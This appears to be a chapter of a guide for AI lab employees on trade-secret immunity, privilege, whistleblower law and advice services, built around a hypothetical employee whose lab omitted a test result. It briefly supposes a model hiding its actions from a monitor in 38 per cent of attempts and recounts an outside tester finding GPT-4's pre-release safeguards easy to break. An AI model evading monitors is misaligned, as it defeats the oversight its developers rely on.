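Privilege keeps a conversation out of evidence, but it does not authorise anyone to share an employer's secrets. For trade secrets, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 does. Under section 1833(b) of title 18, printed in the U.S. Code's *Protection of Trade Secrets* (2022), no individual can be "criminally or civilly liable under any Federal or State trade secret law" for disclosing a trade secret in a way that meets certain conditions.

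The recipient must be an attorney or a federal, state or local government official. The wording is "an attorney", not "the individual's attorney", so it appears to include a lawyer Ana consults but never hires. She may disclose information to an official directly or indirectly, so her lawyer can pass it on. Academics, journalists and colleagues are not on the list.

The disclosure must be made "in confidence", such as in a private meeting with the lawyer. An email to six friends with the lawyer copied in does not qualify.

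Ana must also make the disclosure "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". A suspicion is enough, even if it turns out to be wrong. The "solely" requirement is harder to meet, because employees often go to a lawyer for other reasons too, such as protecting their job or getting a better severance payment.

The section has separate provisions for court cases. Anyone may include a trade secret in a court document filed under seal, which keeps it from the public. An employee who sues over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation may give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case on similar terms. Contractors and consultants have the same immunity as employees.

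Employers must mention the immunity in any contract that governs trade secrets or other confidential information, or refer there to a policy that explains how to report suspected violations. An employer that doesn't give an employee this notice can still sue them, but it cannot recover attorney fees or exemplary damages (extra damages meant as punishment). Ana should look for the notice in her contract and show it to the lawyer.

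Berkeley law professor Peter Menell explained the reasoning behind the immunity in *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). Before 2016, courts recognised a limited public-interest exception for disclosing trade secrets, but its scope was unclear, and even consulting a lawyer carried some risk. Congress limited the immunity to disclosures made to officials and lawyers because both already have duties of confidentiality, so telling them a secret does little harm to its owner.

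### Where the immunity stops

Ana's first difficulty is that the immunity requires her to suspect a violation of law. She is worried about a danger, and the omission may not have been illegal. If she tells a lawyer a trade secret only because she thinks a model is unsafe, the immunity doesn't clearly apply, although privilege still can. One way around this is for her to first describe the situation in general terms and ask which laws a misleading safety report might violate. If the lawyer names one that plausibly applies, she then has a suspected violation to investigate and can share whatever technical detail the lawyer needs.

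The immunity also covers only liability under trade secret law, not breach of contract. Oddly, the statute therefore protects Ana more clearly if she reveals the company's most valuable technical method than if she reveals an embarrassing test result that has no value to a competitor. Courts can avoid that result by refusing to enforce the contract, but they have to find a reason outside the text of section 1833(b).

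Finally, the section does not excuse acts that are otherwise illegal, "such as the unlawful access of material by unauthorized means". The main federal law on this is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits obtaining certain information through unauthorised computer access, among other acts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law*. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read that law narrowly, so an employee who is allowed to open a file does not violate it merely by opening the file for a reason her employer dislikes. Using a colleague's password to get into a folder she is not allowed to open is much riskier. California's computer-crime law, section 502 of the Penal Code, can also apply to a person who had permission to open a file but not to copy it.

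### How courts have applied the immunity

The first reported decision went against the employee. Timothy Loftus, a director at the insurer Unum, spoke to the company's in-house lawyers in September 2016 as part of an internal investigation into how it handled claims. Over the next eight days, security cameras recorded him leaving the office with boxes, a briefcase and shopping bags of documents, once on a Sunday and once in the evening. He gave documents to his lawyer, who copied them, and he refused to return them to Unum. Unum sued him for taking trade secrets and for conversion, which means wrongfully keeping another person's property.

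In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), Loftus asked the federal district court in Massachusetts to dismiss the case because he had given the papers to his lawyer to investigate wrongdoing. Judge Timothy Hillman refused because the record did not yet show what Loftus had taken, whether all of it had gone to the lawyer, or whether he planned to use it for anything else. Hillman ordered Loftus and his lawyer to deliver the documents to the court by the next day, destroy all copies and give nothing to anyone else without permission. He based this order only on the conversion claim, which the immunity does not cover.

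Menell thought the decision defeated the purpose of the law. He argued that an immunity should spare a person from having to fight a lawsuit, and Loftus had to fight one because Unum questioned his motives. Menell proposed that once an employee swears that he gave the documents only to a lawyer or an official, for a permitted purpose, the employer should have to produce concrete evidence to the contrary. That rule is sensible for an employee who describes a problem to her lawyer in a meeting, but less persuasive for Loftus, who had removed an unknown quantity of papers that probably included customers' health records. Unum had a legitimate reason to want the papers back even if he was a sincere whistleblower.

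Seyfarth Shaw's *Defend Trade Secrets Act First Claim Tossed Based on Whistleblower Immunity* (2018) reports an early success for an employee, in *Christian v. Lannett*. The case is a weak precedent because the employee disclosed the documents after a court ordered both sides to exchange evidence. The strongest decision for employees came three years later.

Michael Pircio worked for Clearsulting, a consultancy that helped the utility FirstEnergy check its financial controls. In July 2020 he heard that prosecutors had charged the speaker of the Ohio House in a bribery scandal involving the utility. He downloaded 57 FirstEnergy files, allegedly after Clearsulting had fired him, and gave them to a lawyer, who passed them to the SEC. Both companies sued him. In *FirstEnergy Corp. et al v. Pircio* (2021), Judge J. Philip Calabrese of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio dismissed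 the trade-secret claims before either side had gathered evidence.

The companies had argued that Pircio might have had other motives, so he had not acted "solely" to report a violation. The judge answered that they were speculating, and that impure motives would not matter if the files had gone only to his lawyer and the government. The companies also argued that the immunity covers disclosing a secret but not acquiring it improperly. The judge rejected this too, reasoning that it would be nonsensical to protect a whistleblower for handing over information but punish him for having it.

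The judge also ruled that Clearsulting could not sue Pircio for breach of contract over a disclosure that section 1833(b) protects, because its employment agreement had incorporated that section. This helps anyone whose contract contains the same language, as Ana's probably does, but he left the rest of the contract claim open for a state court to decide.

Pircio's lawyer had written to Clearsulting confirming that Pircio had shared the files only with his counsel and, through counsel, with government officials. Luckily for Pircio, the companies attached that letter to their own complaint, which gave the judge the facts he needed. A more careful employer would leave such a letter out of its complaint.

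Other employees have failed to get such claims dismissed because the facts were less clear. According to Mondaq's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Update*, a court refused to dismiss a claim by Argos against a former employee, Young. His lawyer had filed a whistleblower case for him, but Argos alleged that much of what he took had nothing to do with that case. Judge Calabrese described two similar cases. In California, an employee had forwarded dozens of documents to her personal email after learning that her employer was investigating her hours. In Pennsylvania, another had emailed documents to himself, and the court could not tell whether he had given them to a lawyer. A refusal to dismiss means months or years more of litigation, though it is not a finding that the employee broke the law.

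All of these disputes began with copied or removed documents, not with an employee telling a lawyer what she had seen. A conversation leaves no missing documents for the employer to discover, and an employer who suspected that an employee had talked to a lawyer could not normally find out what she had said.

### Copying files for a lawyer

A company may fire an employee who copies files, in which case a court has to decide whether the copying was protected activity. The company may also sue her for breaking her contract, and the court then has to decide whether to enforce the contract.

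In *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance*, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit ruled for a company that had fired an employee over documents she sent to her own lawyers. Kathy Niswander, a claims manager, had joined a group lawsuit accusing the company of paying women less than men, and her lawyers asked for any relevant documents. What she sent included confidential claim files that contained nothing about discrimination, according to Employer Law Report's *Sixth Circuit Applies Balancing Test in Retaliation Case* (2008). Her lawyers gave the documents to the company's lawyers in the normal exchange of evidence, and the company fired her for violating its privacy policy. PLANSPONSOR's *Court Upholds Termination after Privacy Violation During Discrimination Litigation* (2008) reports that Niswander admitted the files were not proof of anything and that she had sent them to jog her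 memory.

The court asked whether her disclosure was reasonable in the circumstances, and weighed six factors:

- how she obtained the documents
- to whom she gave them
- what they contained, including how sensitive they were and how relevant to her claim
- why she gave them
- how broad the employer's privacy policy was
- whether she could have preserved the evidence without violating that policy

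Only the first two arguably favoured her. She had gone to her own lawyers, at their request, but she still lost her job. A handwritten list of dates and incidents would have jogged her memory as well as the claim files did, without exposing any policyholder's details.

Erhart's case shows how courts treat a lawsuit over the contract. He reported several suspected violations at BofI to federal regulators. He also emailed bank files to himself, downloaded others to his own computer and a USB drive, and sent his mother, for safekeeping, a spreadsheet containing customers' social security numbers. In October 2015 he sued the bank for retaliation. BofI sued him in turn and asked the court to reject his whistleblower defences.

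In *Erhart v BofI* (2017), Judge Cynthia Bashant of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California applied the general contract-law rule that a court will not enforce a term if public policy against enforcing it clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. She found that BofI had strong interests in enforcement, including customers' privacy and the protection of trade secrets. But they were not strong enough to stop Erhart from giving information to regulators, so she held the agreement unenforceable to the extent that it barred him from doing so.

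The copied files were a harder question, and she noted that courts disagree about them. In *JDS Uniphase v. Jennings* (2007), a Virginia court applying California law refused to let employees "pilfer a wheelbarrow full of an employer's proprietary documents" because the documents might help them blow the whistle. In *Ruhe v. Masimo* (2012), a California court sided with whistleblowers who had taken only documents relevant to the fraud they alleged. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics* (2011), the Ninth Circuit saw some merit in an exception for whistleblowers but held an employee to her agreement because she had copied files wholesale.

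Judge Bashant let Erhart keep his defence. According to National Law Review's *Court Rules Whistleblowers Can Use Confidential Company Documents to Expose Fraud*, she reasoned that whistleblowers often need documents to support their claims, and that copying them reduces the risk that someone will destroy the evidence before an investigation. She added that "vast and indiscriminate" copying might not be protected. A jury could decide whether even the email to his mother had been reasonably necessary. Outten & Golden's *Erhart v. Botfl Holding, Inc* (2017) welcomed the ruling but warned other whistleblowers not to rely on it, because it depended heavily on the facts of the case.

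The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Erhart Order* (2016) describes an agreed restraining order that required Erhart to return every bank record he had before the courts resolved the dispute. In March 2020, more than four years after the bank sued him, its claims for breach of contract and unlawful computer access were still heading for trial.

These decisions suggest that a court would be more lenient if Ana copied one relevant log than if she copied a folder, and more lenient if that log was about to be lost than if the company had to keep it. They don't establish how many pages she can safely copy. The simplest course is to copy nothing and tell the lawyer the file's exact name and location. If a case follows, the lawyer can demand the file from the company, and a regulator with the right powers can do so earlier. The company may delete the file first, which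 is a reason to see the lawyer soon.

### Bringing in a technical expert

A lawyer who understands Ana's contract may still not know whether her test result is alarming. American courts have partly solved this problem with a rule named after *United States v. Kovel* (1961). Louis Kovel, an accountant employed by a tax law firm, had refused to answer a grand jury's questions about a client. The federal appeals court in New York compared an accountant in that position to an interpreter. If a lawyer needs the accountant's help to understand what the client is saying, the accountant's presence should not destroy the privilege. But the court also held that there is no privilege if the client wants the accountant's advice rather than the lawyer's.

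AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants* tells insiders that a lawyer can bring in technical experts under privilege and so protect the conversations from later subpoenas. This is often right but too confident. Ana mainly wants to know whether the result is dangerous, and *Kovel* does not protect technical advice that a client wants for its own sake. In *United States v. Richey* (2011), the Ninth Circuit held that privilege did not cover an appraiser's valuation of land for a tax return, even though the clients' law firm had hired the appraiser. The same court held in 2021 that when a communication has both a legal and a non-legal purpose, the primary purpose determines whether it is privileged.

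The arrangement is safer if the legal question comes before the technical one. Suppose Ana's lawyer thinks the company had to disclose the result if it showed the model could evade its developer's control, but needs technical help to tell whether it did. The lawyer, rather than Ana, should then choose and hire the expert, put the questions in writing and receive the answers. If Ana has already discussed the result with the academic, hiring the academic afterwards will not make that conversation privileged. Her odds of keeping the lawyer's communications with the expert privileged would be somewhat better in a California court, because the state's Evidence Code allows a lawyer to share a client's communication with people reasonably necessary to the purpose of the consultation.

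A second protection, which lawyers call work product, covers material that a lawyer, or someone working for the lawyer, prepares because a lawsuit is expected. Robins Kaplan's *Applying the Attorney-Client Privilege to Investigations Involving Attorneys* explains that it can cover the written results of a lawyer's investigation. This protection may not help someone like Ana, who is still wondering whether anything is wrong and does not expect a lawsuit. Both protections also weaken if the expert later testifies, so lawyers often hire one expert to advise and another to testify.

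A less discussed uncertainty is whether Ana may share confidential information with an expert. *Kovel* concerns privilege and does not give her that permission. The trade-secret immunity covers disclosures to attorneys and officials, and an outside engineer is neither. Her lawyer could argue that telling the lawyer's own assistant is the same as telling the lawyer, and a court might well agree, but none of the decisions described above settles the point. The lawyer can reduce the risk by having the expert sign a confidentiality agreement and by first asking the question in abstract terms. An expert who works for a competing lab is a bad choice, however well qualified, because the company could easily show harm.

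### Can talking to a lawyer breach an NDA?

The Tech Worker Handbook says that talking to a lawyer never breaches an NDA, then adds that attorney-client privilege protects what the client says. The second claim is broadly true, but it doesn't prove the first. Privilege stops the company from finding out about a breach, but it doesn't make the breach lawful.

Some contracts, read literally, forbid employees from talking to a lawyer about confidential information. BofI's agreement barred Erhart from disclosing such information "in any manner whatsoever" unless his work required it or the bank agreed in writing, and the clause had no exception for lawyers. But a company would face serious obstacles if it tried to enforce such a clause against an employee who had only asked for legal advice. If the information was a trade secret and the employee suspected a violation of law, the federal immunity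 would protect her from a trade-secret claim. If not, a court could still refuse to enforce the clause on grounds of public policy, because people cannot use their legal rights if they may not ask what those rights are. To win a contract case in California, the company would also have to prove that the breach caused it damage, which would be hard if the employee spoke only to a lawyer bound to keep the conversation secret.

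So the handbook is right in practice about ordinary speech, but "never" is too strong. The claim doesn't hold for the company's own legal advice, and it doesn't cover documents, which is where employees have got into trouble. Encode's *Whistleblower Protections*, a guide for AI employees, is more cautious. It warns that whistleblower protections don't always allow employees to ignore an NDA, and recommends seeing a lawyer before making any disclosure that might conflict with one.

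### What Ana can tell a lawyer, and what she should leave behind

Ana should look for a lawyer who represents employees, preferably one who has handled whistleblower cases. According to the handbook, lawyers work for a share of the winnings only when winnings are likely. Ana wants advice and has nothing to win yet, so she would normally pay by the hour or a flat fee, unless she goes to one of the organisations that provide free lawyers.

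At the meeting she can describe the missing result in her own words, say when she saw it and who else knows about it, and explain why the omission worries her. She can repeat what the evaluation team told her. The lawyer will need to know what the result appears to show, but probably not how the model works, so she can leave out the technical methods unless the lawyer asks. If she is seeking advice about a suspected violation of law, it would help for the lawyer to state that in the engagement letter, because the immunity depends on her purpose.

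She can bring her employment contract, the published safety report and a timeline she wrote at home from memory. She should leave behind the test log, screenshots of it, source code, internal messages, other people's personal data, and anything written by the company's lawyers. She also should not look for more information in systems she doesn't normally use.

If she has already emailed the log to herself, she should tell the lawyer at the start and leave everything as it is until she has an answer. Deleting the log, even with good intentions, can look like destroying evidence. BofI accused Erhart of, among other things, deleting hundreds of files from his work laptop.

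## Advice services for AI lab employees

Ana's lawyer can tell her what she may say, but probably not whether the missing test result is dangerous. Several small nonprofits try to help people in her position. Third Opinion finds independent experts for lab employees but doesn't accept confidential information. Psst, The Signals Network and LASST provide lawyers, so Ana can tell them the facts, but they know more about whistleblowing than about evaluating models. None of the four was created by statute, unlike the Dutch Whistleblowers Authority.

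### How Third Opinion works

AIWI, which runs the campaign for published whistleblowing policies, launched Third Opinion in late 2024, when it was still called OAISIS. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a 2025 podcast interview, AIWI's founder Karl Koch says one of that year's OpenAI whistleblowers helped develop the service. It is free. At the launch, its founders wrote that they "do not support the sharing of confidential information to third parties" through it.

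AIWI's *Third Opinion* sets out the procedure. The employee writes a question that contains no confidential facts and doesn't identify her or her employer. She submits it from a private computer over Tor, a network that hides where a message comes from. She has to keep logging in to check for a reply, because AIWI stores no address for notifying her. Staff then arrange an anonymous voice call to sharpen the question and discuss who could answer it. She doesn't name her employer, but she tells them what type of organisation it is so that they can choose independent experts.

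AIWI recruits experts for each question. The employee can suggest names and can insist on knowing who each expert is before they see the question. Experts must first accept confidentiality terms. They may let the question inform their own research, but they may not reveal that it reached them through Third Opinion, and they must never advise anyone to break a contract. AIWI relays their answers and any follow-up questions, which can take several weeks. It deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity, or earlier if the employee asks.

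If the answers settle Ana's worry, the process ends there. If they don't, AIWI offers to connect her with lawyers, who can hear the confidential facts. AIWI says it can then introduce the same experts to those lawyers where the law permits. The experts' earlier answers would still not be privileged, but that does Ana little harm if her original question revealed nothing sensitive.

The experts would not know who Ana's employer was, so they could not act against it even if they wanted to. This keeps asking for advice well separated from whistleblowing.

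### Tom's question

AIWI illustrates the service with an invented employee, Tom, who works at "Omega AI Labs". Tom notices that his lab does not publish the evaluations it runs on its models. He isn't sure whether he is overreacting, and he does not want outsiders to learn about the practice. He submits the question "Should my lab publish their model evals?"

On the call, AIWI's staff help Tom replace his question with three better ones. He now asks what should determine whether a lab publishes its capability evaluations, when it should or should not publish them, and what precedents leading labs have set. Tom suggests two researchers, and AIWI knows a third. About three weeks later he has their answers, which he can use to persuade his team to change its policy.

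The words "my lab" in Tom's first version suggest that he works somewhere that doesn't publish its evaluations, and an expert who knows nothing about the lab could say little more than "it depends". The new version reveals less and gets a better answer, because the experts describe the conditions that matter and Tom checks them against facts that only he has.

The story is invented and ends happily, so it is not evidence that the service works. Tom also has an easier problem than Ana, because anyone can see whether a lab publishes its evaluations, but outsiders can't see which results labs leave out of their safety reports. AIWI warns that answers about precedent draw only on public information. An expert could therefore tell Ana how dangerous a result like hers would be, but might not know whether labs normally leave such results out.

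### Three versions of Ana's question

Suppose the missing result comes from a test of whether the model can hide its actions from a monitoring system. Ana could ask about it in at least three ways:

- "How should a lab decide which test results to include in a safety report?"
- "Suppose a model hid its actions from a monitor in 1, 10 or 50 per cent of attempts. At what level should the safety report mention this, and what would be a good reason to leave it out?"
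- "A model hid its actions from a monitor in 38 per cent of attempts, and the lab omitted this from the safety report it published this month. How serious is that?"

The first version is safe but too general to help Ana much. The third would get the most useful answer, but it contains the confidential result, and the date narrows the source to the few labs that published a report that month. Leaving out the company's name or adding the word "hypothetically" would not fix this.

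The second version has most of the benefit of the third, because Ana can see where the real figure falls on the experts' scale without telling them what it is. An expert may still guess that a lab has a model that evades monitors. Ana could make that less likely by also asking about two other kinds of test, though this would take more of the experts' time.

Even the second version may leave out an important detail. An expert might say that the answer depends on whether the lab tested the finished model or an early one. Ana can then decide whether revealing that is safe, or ask for an answer for each case. Since each added detail makes the question easier to trace, it makes sense to start with a general question and add only the details that would change the answer.

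AIWI suggests considering whether a knowledgeable colleague who read the question could work out where it came from. Talking to colleagues first makes this more likely. The second version of Ana's question might fail the test if she has already asked the evaluation team why the result is missing, because anyone on that team who saw it would think of her.

Careful wording is especially important because nobody at Third Opinion acts as Ana's lawyer, so the conversation is not privileged. The founders said at the launch that a court could force them to hand over any conversation they had not yet deleted, and gave this as a reason to leave out confidential information. Deleting a conversation from AIWI's server in Germany would not necessarily erase an expert's own notes. AIWI also admits that it cannot guarantee anonymity. AI safety is a small field, and somebody on the call might recognise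 Ana's voice.

### Services that can hear the facts

Ana can be much more specific with the three services that provide lawyers. According to AIWI's *Get help with your legal fees*, all three offer free, privileged legal advice, will advise people who have not yet disclosed anything, and allow an anonymous first consultation. They decide case by case whom to help.

Psst is a nonprofit for insiders in the tech industry and government, co-founded in September 2024 by the whistleblower lawyer Jennifer Gibson. By August 2025 it had five employees and a network of lawyers who work either for free or for a share of any award (Jones, 2025, *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight*). According to AIWI, Psst's lawyers can practise in California, New York and Washington DC. Psst also helps clients with the press, psychological support and security.

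The Signals Network has supported whistleblowers since 2017, in health care, government and other companies as well as tech. Its help goes well beyond legal advice and, according to Jones, includes housing and mental health care. Gibson was its legal director before she started Psst.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) specialises in AI safety. Tyler Whitmer, a commercial litigator, founded it in 2024. Its defence fund pays only legal expenses, and only for US legal issues, but it interprets legal expenses broadly. According to AIWI's *LASST*, they can include technical consultants whose work relates to the legal services. The fund could therefore pay for Ana's lawyer to hire an expert to interpret the test result. It can also help a whistleblower's relatives and other supporters, so Ana's friend could apply if the company demanded evidence from him.

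It is unclear whether the fund is still operating. Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry, *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund*, marked it as inactive in April 2026, but AIWI presents it as open to applicants. Ana should ask LASST before counting on money from the fund.

| Service | What Ana can tell it | What it provides | What it can pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third Opinion | Only an abstracted question | Answers from independent experts, then an introduction to lawyers | No grants of its own |
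| Psst | Confidential facts, but no documents in the first message | Lawyers, help with the press, and matching with colleagues who share a concern | Court costs, security, mental health care and living expenses, with limited help for outside lawyers |
| The Signals Network | Confidential facts, once she is speaking to a lawyer | Lawyers, psychological support and help with the press | Outside lawyers, court costs, security, mental health care and short-term living expenses |
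| LASST | Confidential facts, but not in the first message | Lawyers who specialise in AI safety | Legal expenses in the United States, including some technical experts |

LASST asks for only a very general description in the first message, with nothing that might breach a duty to an employer. Psst asks for details of the concern straight away, through an encrypted form, according to AIWI's *Psst.org*. LASST's approach is safer for Ana because its lawyers can check for conflicts of interest before she says anything confidential. She could also limit her first message to Psst, saying only that she works at an AI lab and wants advice about a safety report.

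AIWI recommends that employees approach one organisation at a time unless the matter is urgent, so that fewer people know about the case. If the first organisation cannot help, it can refer the employee to another with the employee's consent.

### Psst's Safe

Psst's most unusual service is the Safe, an online deposit box it opened in January 2025. The Safe is a kind of information escrow, in which a third party holds a person's account of events and releases it only on conditions the person has set.

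The idea comes from *Information Escrows* (2012), by Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic. They considered people who would report sexual harassment if they knew that others had the same complaint, but did not want to be the first to accuse someone. They proposed that each person lodge a complaint with an intermediary, who would forward it only once somebody else had complained about the same harasser. Callisto, a nonprofit, later built an encrypted system of this kind for reporting sexual assault at American colleges. Gibson says Psst loosely modelled the Safe on that system, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's article *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*.

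A depositor writes a description of her concern, which her browser encrypts before sending. She can then have Psst's lawyers read the deposit and contact her straight away, have them leave it sealed unless someone else deposits a related concern, or save it privately as a dated record for possible use later. GIJN reported that the last option was not yet working, but Psst's site now offers it.

The depositor can label the deposit with her employer, her department and the type of concern. Psst's lawyers compare these unencrypted labels to look for possible matches. If they find one, a lawyer opens both deposits to confirm it and contacts each person separately. Neither learns who the other is unless both agree to work together. According to Psst, each depositor decides whether any information goes to a regulator or a journalist, and can walk away at any point.

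Matching is harder for AI safety than for harassment, where two people who accuse the same man have an obvious connection. Employees of the same lab might choose the label "AI safety" for unrelated problems, or describe the same missing result under different labels. A lawyer who reads the deposits can catch a false match but may never notice that two deposits with different labels describe the same problem.

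The depositor also has to trust Psst. Its lawyers have given their word not to read a sealed deposit, but they have the technical means to open it. TIME notes that a lawyer holds the decryption key, so an opponent could sue Psst to try to obtain it. Psst promises to fight any such demand.

Employers could also abuse the matching. A manager loyal to the company could deposit a fake concern about a missing test result and ask to hear from Psst only if the concern matched another. A call from a Psst lawyer would then reveal that somebody else had deposited something similar. The manager would not learn the person's name, but might be able to work it out if only six people knew about the test.

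Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab has built prototypes meant to reduce the need for trust. Nora Trapp, an engineer there, describes a system that encrypts each deposit so that only the recipient can read it, then splits it into fragments held on independent servers. The servers release their fragments only when enough matching deposits have arrived, and the recipient needs a minimum number of fragments to rebuild the message. With five servers and a minimum of three, a single server could leak its fragment early without exposing anything, or fail without blocking a legitimate release. Someone who collected enough fragments would still need the recipient's key. With this design, Psst's lawyers could not read a lone deposit, and a court order against Psst alone would not unseal it.

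The lab also built ways for depositors to prove where they work without giving their names. In one, the employee emails herself a randomly generated shopping list from her work account. The company's mail server adds a digital signature, which proves that the message came from a company address. This would keep out most impostors, but not the loyal manager, who does work there. It also leaves a trace on the employer's systems, although a shopping list is unlikely to attract attention. The Applied Social Media Lab describes these tools as prototypes, and Psst says its lawyers still do the matching by hand.

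### Is a deposit already a disclosure?

A deposit is not yet whistleblowing in the usual sense, because Psst cannot act on it without the depositor's consent. It could still breach her contract if it counts as sharing confidential information with a third party, which probably depends on which of the three options she chooses.

If Ana asks for a lawyer straight away, the deposit is the first message in a legal consultation, so the protections for talking to a lawyer should apply, with the same limits. By choosing to be contacted, now or after a match, she confirms to Psst that her "intent is to seek legal advice". That statement would be useful evidence of her purpose, but a court could still find another purpose if she had written in the deposit that she wanted the story in a newspaper.

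If she chooses to wait for a match, her position is less certain. She could argue that she has disclosed nothing, because nobody has read the deposit. The company could reply that she sent its information to an outside organisation that can open the deposit at any time. The company could also question whether she is really seeking legal advice if she wants it only when a colleague has the same concern. None of the court decisions on whistleblowers' documents described earlier involved an encrypted deposit, so a lawyer could not give her a confident answer.

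The private record is the hardest to defend as legal advice, because Ana has not asked anyone for any. Psst also describes the Safe as a place to "share non-public information of public interest", and an employer's lawyer would quote that phrase. If she only wants a dated record, a timeline written at home from memory would serve almost as well, and she would not have to send it to anyone.

The waiting option would be safer if Ana put very little in the deposit, such as her employer's name and a note that she has a question about what a published safety report should contain. Psst's lawyers might still spot a match from the labels, and she could tell them the rest once they were advising her.

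### Informal advisers

In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety practices through the project AI Lab Watch, offered confidential calls to lab employees. He would tell them what he knew about the labs' safety work and put potential whistleblowers in touch with people who could help.

Someone soon asked Stein-Perlman for strong evidence that he was unusually trustworthy with confidences, since callers would be risking a lot. He admitted he could not really demonstrate this. Another person vouched for his integrity but did not think he had much experience with confidential information. Stein-Perlman pointed out that others, including Kelsey Piper, were also willing to talk to potential whistleblowers, so nobody had to rely on him. He committed to the service for only a month, and it is unclear whether it still exists.

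The objection was fair, and it would apply to almost anyone, because people can't prove they keep secrets by revealing the ones they have kept. Lawyers have the same problem, but a lawyer who betrays a client can lose the right to practise. Someone like Stein-Perlman is more useful as a source of public information. Ana could ask him what other labs' safety reports have included without saying anything about her own lab's.

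Seeking advice informally can be risky, as Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, found. In late 2022 he was an outside tester looking for dangerous behaviour in GPT-4 before its release. He found the safety measures trivially easy to break, and OpenAI's staff would not tell him what else they had planned. He described what he was seeing to friends who worked on AI safety, and went to the board after one of them suggested it. OpenAI then removed him from the programme because he had talked to outsiders. By his account, the company also hinted that METR, another tester, might lose access if it worked with people OpenAI did not trust.

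Labenz thinks that if Third Opinion had existed, he could have checked his concerns without giving OpenAI that reason to remove him. He is not neutral, since he donates to AIWI and helps it raise money. He concedes that OpenAI might have removed him anyway for going over his contacts' heads. But his friends' advice may have prevented something worse, because he says he might have gone to the press without it.

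He learned that his concerns were partly mistaken when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November with better safety measures than the ones he had tested. Neither his friends nor Third Opinion's experts could have known about them. An outsider can tell Ana whether a result like hers would normally be alarming, but not whether her company has already fixed the problem.

### Who uses these services

AIWI has not published figures on how many people have used Third Opinion or what they did afterwards. Koch estimates that only a few thousand people worldwide could notice the most serious problems, and that critical cases may number in the dozens. A service this specialised could be worthwhile even with very few users.

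Psst has been more open. GIJN reports that it received about 100 requests for support in its first year, including deposits in the Safe from 55 employees. Most people wanted to speak to a lawyer immediately. Gibson said the matching had worked at least once but would not give details. With 55 depositors spread across the tech industry and government, two were unlikely to come from the same lab with the same concern, so Ana could wait a long time for a match.

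The Signals Network's *Meeting the Moment* reports that requests for the organisation's help rose by 289 per cent in the first half of 2025 compared with a year earlier. The increase is hard to interpret without knowing the earlier number of requests, and it covers every industry the organisation serves. LASST has not published usage figures.

Psst's known successes are all disclosures. It helped former Microsoft employees reveal that the company was marketing AI to oil producers, and it found a lawyer for Attaullah Baig, WhatsApp's former head of security, who sued Meta over alleged security flaws. People who took advice and decided that nothing was wrong have no reason to publicise it. Readers therefore cannot judge from published cases how well these services help someone like Ana, who may turn out to have nothing to report.

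Most lab employees may not know that they can ask for advice. In AIWI's survey of insiders, more than 90 per cent could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers, and about half had little confidence in their ability to judge risks. Koch did not say how many people responded. AIWI recruited respondents largely through its own network, so employees outside it are probably even less aware of such organisations.

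The people who run these services also campaign. In October 2026, Koch, Amber Scorah (Psst's co-founder) and a third author attacked OpenAI's record on disclosing incidents and its treatment of safety staff (*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch 2026). An adviser who wants labs to be more open may find a concern more convincing than it deserves, and a lab that discovered the conversation might assume the worst about it. Third Opinion reduces the risk of a biased answer by sending the question to experts outside AIWI. Psst also helps people reach journalists, so Ana should say at the start that she wants to know whether there is a problem at all.

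## When a disclosure counts as protected whistleblowing in the United States

If the advice persuades Ana to report the missing result, she will want to know whether her company can punish her for it. No general federal statute protects whistleblowers in private companies, so she would have to rely on various state and federal laws, each of which protects only certain information given to certain people. Nearly all of them cover disclosures to government agencies and to her own managers. Almost none cover disclosures to friends, academics or advice services without lawyers, so telling the people who can best help her decide is usually not protected.

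### California's general whistleblower law

*How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the Institute for Law & AI, describes section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code as the most important existing protection for frontier lab staff, because most of the labs have their headquarters in the state. The section applies to employees in general, so it covers Ana whatever her job at the lab.

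Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5* (2026) reproduces the current wording of the statute's first part, which protects an employee who gives information to a government or law enforcement agency, to a person with authority over her, or to another employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. It also protects her if she testifies before a public body holding an inquiry. She must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information reveals a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal regulation. She is covered even if she turns out to be wrong, and even if making such reports is part of her job.

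California courts have read these conditions generously. In *Ross v. County of Riverside* (2019), a prosecutor urged his superiors to drop a murder charge that he thought they could not prove. An appeals court let his retaliation claim go ahead even though he never told his superiors which law they would be breaking. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), the state Supreme Court held that a disclosure counts even if the recipient already knows about the violation. Ana's company therefore couldn't defeat her claim by showing that her manager had approved the omission.

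A tentative question could leave Ana with less protection than a blunt complaint. The law protects "disclosing information", and if she only asks why the result is missing, the company can argue that she disclosed nothing and suspected nothing. If she does suspect a violation, she should say so, preferably in writing.

The section also forbids an employer to retaliate against an employee because it believes she "may disclose" information to one of the listed recipients. This helps an advice-seeker a little. Suppose the company learns that Ana has described the result to an academic, and dismisses her. § 1102.5 protects her if the company acted because it expected her to go to a regulator next, but not if it acted because she had given an outsider confidential information. The company will naturally give the second reason. Ana would have to show that the first probably contributed to the dismissal.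 The company could then try to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway, which her breach of contract would make much easier.

LegalFina's *Section § 1101*, a plain-language summary of this part of the code, says the protection does not cover revealing trade secrets or communications between lawyer and client. The federal immunity for trade secrets partly fills this gap, but Ana would do better to leave technical methods out of a first report and let her lawyer decide how to supply them.

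The biggest weakness of § 1102.5 is that it protects reports of legal violations but not reports of danger alone. LawAI gives the example of a lab that releases a model even though tests show that users can fairly easily get it to give effective help with a biological weapon. If a tester warned the government, § 1102.5 would not stop the lab from firing the tester unless the release broke some law or regulation.

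### Whom SB 53 covers, and for what

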